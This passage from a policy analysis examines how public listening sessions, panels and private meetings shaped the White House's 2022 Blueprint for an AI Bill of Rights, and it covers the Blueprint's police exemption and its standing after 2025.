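- People should be able to opt out of an automated system and have a person handle their case instead.
- A tool should be relevant to the task, and the organisation using it should check that it works locally. A test that predicts good sales staff at one company may predict nothing at another.
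- Independent auditors should examine systems, with protection for their work.
- Organisations should ask communities for input, publish the main facts about their systems, explain decisions and train the staff who use the tools.
- Notice and consent procedures should protect privacy in ways that suit each use.

The opt-out's usefulness depends on the alternative. For example, a tenant who needs a flat this month can't realistically opt out if the human review takes six weeks.

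### AI and democratic values

This was the most technical panel. Kathy Pham, a technologist at the FTC, moderated. All five speakers were researchers or worked for technology companies. They included independent scholar Timnit Gebru, Parity AI chief executive Liz O'Sullivan, and Wortman Vaughan of Microsoft Research.

Each panellist warned about using AI where the stakes are high, given biased data, opaque decisions and a lack of public trust. Their remedies were mostly about design. Various panellists wanted the people affected by a system to help design it, and wanted explanations suited to whoever receives them. For example, an engineer looking for a fault needs to know how the model processes its data, while someone refused a loan needs to know which facts counted against them and how to correct a mistake. Panellists also said that people should trust people rather than technologies,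 and called for public consultation and continued transparency after release.

### Social welfare and development

Michele Evermore, who worked on modernising unemployment insurance at the Labor Department, moderated the panel with the most obvious clash of interests. The panelists included Blake Hall, founder and chief executive of ID.me, which checked unemployment claimants' identities for many states, and Julia Simon-Mishel, a supervising attorney at Philadelphia Legal Assistance.

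The dispute over such checks was already public. Five months earlier, Human Rights Watch's *Facial Recognition Problems Denying US Workers Unemployment Lifeline* (2021) had described a grocery delivery worker in Houston who applied for benefits in January and was turned down after she failed an automated identity check. Sharon Dietrich, the litigation director at another Philadelphia legal-aid organisation, identified two main obstacles for clients who had to use ID.me. Some struggled with the technology. Others lacked the identity documents that the company accepted, and more accurate face matching would not help them.

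OSTP did not report what either Hall or Simon-Mishel said. According to its summary, panellists described the growing use of technology to detect fraud, verify identity and cut costs, and various panellists warned that a system can save an agency work by creating more for claimants. For example, a clerk no longer has to check a document at a counter, but the claimant now needs a phone, a camera and an internet connection. Panellists also described a feedback loop in which agencies collect data from communities and then use it in ways that reinforce inequality.

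Several remedies were the same as those at the equal opportunities panel, including early community input, clear notice and explanations, and a way to opt out and deal with a person. Various panellists added that agencies must pay benefits on time. Someone who wins an appeal after four months may have lost their home by then.

The boldest proposal was to let automated systems grant benefits but never take them away. Agencies would use their data to find eligible people and offer them support, and only a person could refuse a claim. The government would then bear the consequences of many software errors, which it can do more easily than a claimant can. However, wrongful approvals would cost public money, and preventing fraud was a major reason for adopting identity checks. Also, if the software approves some groups more readily than others, the rest would still have to wait for a person to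 decide their claims.

Concerns about identity checks continued after the consultation. In 2023, the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General warned that contractors using facial recognition might not give claimants fair and secure access to unemployment benefits. It found that up to 15 of 24 states had contracts without the recommended privacy and security measures.

### Health care

Micky Tripathi, the national coordinator for health information technology, moderated the panel. The Center for American Progress' event page, *Bill of Rights for an Automated Society*, lists six panellists, but OSTP's final list has five, omitting Finale Doshi-Velez, a computer scientist at Harvard.

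This panel has the best written record of the six because *Artificial Intelligence Must Help Advance Health Equity and Reduce Systemic Inequalities*, a Center for American Progress press release from the same day, quotes all five speakers by name. Ziad Obermeyer of the University of California, Berkeley, described an algorithm that had put healthier white patients ahead of sicker Black patients for extra primary care and home visits. He said that the country had no system for regulating algorithms like the one it has for drugs, and that algorithms should be "measured against civil rights laws".

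Dorothy Roberts, a professor of law and sociology at the University of Pennsylvania, was wary of that comparison. She feared that regulating AI as a medical device would draw attention to "efficacy, accuracy, and access" and away from the assumptions built into the technology. David Jones, a Harvard historian of medicine, gave an example when he called for an end to the use of race in diagnostic and treatment algorithms. A regulator could approve a formula with a racial adjustment because it predicts well on average, without asking whether race belongs in it. But a regulator could also ask that question, so Roberts's argument supports a broader review more than it supports no review.

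Mark Schneider, an adviser to the hospital system ChristianaCare, complained instead that health care was "not embracing the full potential of AI". He said the hardest part was getting clinicians to work with devices that could do what only doctors had done before. He also worried that patients without broadband, suitable devices or a private place for a video appointment would fall behind. Jamila Michener, a political scientist at Cornell, wanted the people with the most to lose to help decide which technologies to develop and how to evaluate them.

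### Agreement and disagreement across the panels

According to OSTP's summaries, speakers at all six panels raised the idea that affected people should have a say. At four panels, speakers wanted this to begin while a system was still being designed. Five panels discussed some form of transparency, such as public reporting or notice. Other remedies had less support. Only the equal opportunities and social welfare panels discussed letting people opt out of an automated system in favour of a person, and only the equal opportunities panel called for independent audits. Opting out makes more sense for a job application than for a licence plate reader, which drivers can't refuse.

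OSTP rarely says who held which view. It writes that "some" or "various" panellists made a point, often adding that they did so "individually". That wording may be a legal precaution, because federal law puts extra requirements on groups that give agencies collective advice. Because of the wording, readers cannot tell whether companies supported the opt-outs and audits, or whether anyone besides Holshouser's side of the consumer panel asked for room to innovate.

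The summaries also make the panels look more united than they were. They omit Polli's argument that algorithms could improve on older hiring tests, Malinowski's point about police discretion, and the difference between Obermeyer and Roberts over regulation. The recordings are the best way to find out who disagreed with whom, especially for the other three panels.

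## How far the input shaped the Blueprint

In the official archived copy of the Blueprint, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy addresses five principles directly to the American public:

1. Safe and effective systems: "You should be protected from unsafe or ineffective systems." Developers should consult the people affected, test a system before release, monitor it afterwards and be prepared to withdraw it.
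2. Algorithmic discrimination protections: "You should not face discrimination by algorithms." Developers should use representative data, test for unequal results and guard against proxies, such as a zip code that stands in for race.
3. Data privacy: "you should have agency over how data about you is used." Organisations should collect only what they strictly need, and should not use continuous surveillance in education, work or housing.
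4. Notice and explanation: "You should know that an automated system is being used." Its operator should also explain how it contributed to a decision about you.
5. Human alternatives, consideration, and fallback: "You should be able to opt out" where that is appropriate, and reach a person who can quickly fix a problem.

The principles fill only three pages. A technical companion of about 40 pages gives examples of harm for each principle, lists what people should expect of a system, and gives examples of existing laws and practices consistent with the principles. The companion is far more specific than the principles. For instance, it asks developers to report error rates for each demographic group and to compare a system's performance with that of the people or procedures it would replace.

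### What was already in the Wired article

OSTP's claim that the public played "a central role" is hardest to support for the principles themselves, because Lander and Nelson had published most of the principles' substance in October 2021.

| Proposed in October 2021 | Closest principle in October 2022 | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| Right to know when and how AI influences a decision | Notice and explanation | Who is responsible for the system; explanations suited to the audience and the risk |
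| Freedom from AI that nobody has carefully audited | Safe and effective systems; algorithmic discrimination protections | Public consultation; the option not to release a system; independent evaluation |
| Freedom from pervasive or discriminatory surveillance | Data privacy | Consent, limits on data collection, deletion; extra protection in fields such as health and education |
| Right to meaningful recourse after harm | Human alternatives, consideration, and fallback | A way to avoid the automated system in the first place |

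All four proposals survived. The number rose to five mainly because the drafters split the proposal on audits in two.

The Blueprint also reuses some examples from the Wired article. Lander and Nelson had warned of hiring tools that "learn the features of a company's employees", and the Blueprint describes a tool that "learned the features of a company's employees". At least four news stories linked in the article reappear in the Blueprint's endnotes. They cover a wrongful arrest in New Jersey, Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool, Google's biased sentiment analyser and students' revolt against exam monitoring.

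Many of the ideas are older still. The drafters acknowledged a debt to a 1973 federal report on computer records, whose principles for handling personal information later shaped privacy laws around the world. Sorelle Friedler of OSTP said at a December 2022 event that she was "in no way claiming that we are breaking new ground" with the Blueprint's principles (transcribed in Brookings' *Unpacking the White House Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, 2022).

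In a 2026 interview on the 99% Invisible episode *Constitution Breakdown #9*, Nelson also said the five principles were not new, but she described them as "really distilled from those conversations" with the public. That description fits the additions much better than the original four ideas, because the listening sessions and panels came too late to supply those. OSTP had heard from some advocates before October 2021, however, including the civil rights coalition that wrote to it in July.

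### What grew during the year

The opt-out is among the provisions most likely to have been shaped by public input. It lets people avoid a system rather than seek recourse after it has harmed them. Two panels and the ACLU had asked for some kind of human or in-person alternative. The Blueprint limits the opt-out to cases where it is "appropriate", given reasonable expectations in the context. But it also says that human help should be timely and should not put an unreasonable burden on the public, which would rule out a nominal alternative that takes months.

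The social welfare panel's boldest idea was that software should grant benefits but never take them away. The Blueprint has a weaker counterpart. It calls for a person to consider adverse or high-risk decisions in sensitive fields such as health and employment, but software could still recommend a refusal.

Jerome Greco, who supervises digital forensics at the Legal Aid Society in New York, doubted that a human check would be enough. He said at the Brookings event that a judge who follows a computer's sentencing advice can point to that advice if things go badly, while a judge who overrides it takes the blame. A human check therefore works only if the person can disagree with the system without risking their career.

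Consultation with affected communities also became a larger part of the proposals. In Wired, the two officials had complained that developers lacked diverse perspectives. The companion asks developers to consult the public from design through to maintenance, record the concerns people raise and reconsider the system in response. Speakers at all six panels had wanted affected people to have a say. However, the criminal justice panel had also recommended advisory boards and payment for community members, and the companion's paragraph on consultation includes neither. It allows consultation to be confidential before a company launches a product and limited for police systems.

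Several smaller details in the Blueprint also match points raised at the panels, including access for outside auditors, retesting when an organisation uses a system in a new setting, and limits on the reuse of criminal justice and housing data.

The evidence that the panels widened the Blueprint's scope is weaker. The move from "AI" to "automated systems" looks like a response to the panels, which discussed plenty of simple software, but OSTP had already called the project a "Bill of Rights for an Automated Society" five days before the first panel. The final definition covers almost any use of computation to make or inform decisions, but excludes background infrastructure such as web hosting. Friedler explained that the drafters had defined the scope by a system's impact because technical choices change quickly.

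Friedler credited the technical companion to feedback from businesses, engineers and policymakers, who she said had told OSTP that they needed resources to guide new protections. "We took that feedback to heart", she said. Venkatasubramanian, however, told Hendrix that the team had intended from the start to pair principles with practical instructions. The two accounts could both be true, but the Wired article does not mention a handbook, so the requests may at least have made the companion longer and more detailed.

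### Exam monitoring and facial recognition in housing

None of the Blueprint's 115 endnotes cites an individual comment from the consultation. Readers can trace a comment into the text only by comparing the wording and looking at the sources OSTP cited instead.

The closest match between the input and the Blueprint is on remote exam monitoring. At the first listening session, Ridhi Shetty of CDT warned that monitoring software could flag disabled students as cheating because of their assistive technology. The Blueprint describes this problem in two places, with screen readers and dictation software as examples. An endnote cites a May 2022 CDT report that Shetty co-wrote.

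But OSTP had other ways to learn about it. The endnotes also cite a July 2020 report by the National Disabled Law Students Association and a CDT article from that November. The Wired article had already raised the question of whether webcams should track students during exams. CDT also met privately with OSTP and sent a written response to the RFI. The passage could easily have been in the Blueprint even if Shetty had never spoken.

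The Blueprint matches the testimony less closely on facial recognition in housing. Fabian Rogers, who spoke on the equal opportunities panel, was a tenant who had fought a private landlord's plan to install it. The Blueprint's example is a public housing authority that put cameras at building entrances to help the police, and OSTP's source was a September 2019 New York Times article. Lander and Nelson had also proposed freedom from pervasive surveillance at home before Rogers spoke. His testimony may have strengthened the case for including housing in the privacy principle, but the companion's corresponding list does not mention homes. It covers workplaces, public educational institutions and "public accommodations", a term usually applied to places such as hotels and shops.

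In both cases, journalists and advocates had publicised the harms before OSTP asked anyone about them, so the drafters and the speakers could have drawn on the same work. The Blueprint might therefore resemble the testimony even if the drafters had ignored every speaker. The testimony could still have affected which of the many known harms they included.

If an early draft lacked a point that commenters raised and a later draft included it, that would be much better evidence of their influence. So would a written reply to the comments. Federal agencies generally have to respond to significant comments when they make binding rules, but OSTP was writing a white paper and had no such duty.

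### Bans and binding rules

The listening sessions and the RFI were about biometrics, yet the Blueprint has no separate principle for them. Its five principles also don't ban facial recognition, emotion analysis or any other named technology. *White House Releases a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights"*, a commentary on the newsletter site The Nexus of Privacy, contrasted this with the European Union's AI Act, then a proposal, which would prohibit uses that pose an "unacceptable risk", but found the Blueprint stronger than expected.

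A few of the proposed bans appear in the companion as recommendations. Some respondents wanted to forbid the sale of biometric data. The companion says organisations should not sell sensitive data, which it defines to include biometric data. Others wanted to stop facial recognition that deters protest, and the companion says surveillance systems should not monitor peaceful assembly in a way that limits people's rights. These recommendations are substantial, but a company or police force can ignore them without penalty.

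According to a disclaimer near the front, the Blueprint is non-binding, "does not constitute U.S. government policy" and creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. The Blueprint acknowledges that some of its protections would require new laws, but it takes no position on any existing legislative proposal. OSTP could not make the document binding because it has no power to regulate, but as an office that advises the president, it could have recommended a bill.

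The HR Policy Association, an employers' group that had answered the RFI, described the Blueprint as "a step back" from what the White House had originally called for and summed up the approach as "treading (very) lightly" (*White House Issues Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, 2022). The outcome was fairly comfortable for companies that had opposed bans and preferred voluntary standards.

### The exemption for police and national security

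Another clause in the disclaimer angered some of the Blueprint's supporters. OSTP wrote that the principles do not restrict "any lawful activity of a government agency", including policing, national security and intelligence work. Police may withhold or adjust notice to protect their sources and methods. For defence and national security, OSTP deferred to agencies' existing policies, such as the Department of Defense's ethical principles for AI. It added that federal agencies would remain subject to the courts and to existing privacy and civil liberties oversight.

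The exemption fits poorly with the rest of the document, which uses police errors to show why people need the principles. The examples include wrongful arrests after false face matches and software that kept sending officers to neighbourhoods they already patrolled.

Harlan Yu, Upturn's executive director, told the Brookings audience that he was "extremely troubled" by the disclaimer because policing and national security are where people most need many of these protections. He accepted that politics had probably made it necessary and still considered the Blueprint a major step forward. Greco called the exemption the most disappointing part. He thought it would embolden agencies already used to avoiding scrutiny, and pointed out that four amendments in the original Bill of Rights were meant to control this kind of power. The blog A Future Worth Thinking About complained that such exceptions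 recur throughout the document.

In one of Greco's examples, police use facial recognition to find a possible suspect, then show a witness the person's photo among several others. If the witness picks it, prosecutors can rely on that identification and never present the software's match at trial. The defence then has no hearing at which to challenge the software, even if the photo was included only because the software made a mistake.

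The drafters said little publicly in reply. Friedler was on stage with Yu and Greco but did not address the disclaimer, and the moderator turned to data privacy after Greco's main criticism. Two months earlier, Venkatasubramanian had told Hendrix that there were many known concerns about investigative technology and "very little governance" of it, and that working out how police should use AI was "still work in progress". He was candid about the problem but did not defend the exemption. The best argument for the exemption is that police cannot always warn the people they are investigating. This justifies delaying notice, but it is a poor reason to keep a defendant from learning about the software after an arrest.

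### Private meetings and federal agencies

OSTP's list of private meetings has 56 entries, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, DeepMind, Pinterest, the ACLU, the Warehouse Worker Resource Center and Encode Justice, a youth organisation. Encode Justice may be the "amazing group of high school kids" that Venkatasubramanian mentioned to Hendrix. Nelson told 99% Invisible that everyone on the team set aside "office hours" to talk with people, including students, rabbis and technology companies' lobbyists.

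Nineteen of the listed organisations also answered the RFI, so readers can see what they wanted on biometrics. Meta, Adobe, Intuit and Pinterest are not listed as respondents or panellists. Without minutes, nobody outside the meetings can compare what these companies requested with what OSTP wrote. The list neither shows nor rules out that they had more influence than the people who spoke in public.

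The public email address seems to have drawn fewer messages than OSTP had hoped. Nelson said in the same interview that "we wish more people had taken us up on it".

Federal agencies had another advantage, because OSTP needed their cooperation. Venkatasubramanian said it took time to make sure "everyone in the US government is comfortable with what we were saying". He also had to learn how agencies divide their powers. In the same interview, Alex Engler of Brookings gave an example from hiring, where the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) can act against an employer that uses discriminatory software but not against the company that sells it. The agencies' advice on their powers would have made the companion more practical. It may also have produced some of the exemptions, though only the drafts could confirm that.

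Outside experts generally thought well of the outreach. Greco appreciated the effort to reach "stakeholders and communities", which he thought other projects on AI ethics often neglected. In *How to Read the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), Janet Haven of the research institute Data & Society welcomed the document as a major step. The Legal Aid Society, Upturn, Brookings and Data & Society had all met OSTP privately during the process, so their praise is informative about how OSTP treated them, but they cannot speak for people it never reached.

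### Effect on agencies and standing since January 2025

The White House announced several agency actions alongside the Blueprint. According to its *Fact Sheet* (2022), the Department of Labor was increasing enforcement of rules on reporting workplace surveillance, and the EEOC and Justice Department had issued guidance on hiring algorithms and disability. That guidance came out in May 2022, five months before the Blueprint, so the finished document cannot have caused it. Yu also noted new promises of guidance on tenant screening and AI in classrooms.

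Progress depended on each agency's interest. Engler saw an advantage in letting specialists write rules for their own fields, but warned at the Brookings event that "if the agency doesn't want to do it, you get nothing". He saw very little action on insurance or access to education, and almost none on law enforcement.

The Blueprint's ideas later gained more force inside the government. President Biden issued an executive order on AI in October 2023, and the Office of Management and Budget followed it with guidance for federal agencies. *Recentering Public Values in AI Governance* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2025) describes how this guidance required agencies to consult affected communities, test systems in realistic conditions, give people a way to appeal to a human and, where practicable, offer a human alternative. These requirements closely resemble the Blueprint's ideas, but they covered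 the government's own use of AI, not a private landlord's or employer's. Mulligan was a senior OSTP official in 2023 and 2024, so she was partly assessing her colleagues' work.

The same article quotes a then-forthcoming paper in which Nelson called the Blueprint "civic architecture", meaning that it helps the public take part in AI policy. On this view, a tenant or patient can use the five principles to make a demand without being an expert in machine learning. That benefit is plausible even though the Blueprint is non-binding, but it comes from using the document after publication, so it is not evidence of how much the public shaped it.

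According to 99% Invisible, President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order at the start of his second term and replaced it with one aimed at accelerating AI development. The Blueprint itself had no legal force. OSTP's account of the consultation is now in the Biden White House archive, with a notice that it is "historical material 'frozen in time'". Nelson has turned her attention to the states, where she thinks legislators are closer to the people AI systems harm. She cited Colorado's attempt at a broad AI law and argued that states should have time to learn which approaches work.
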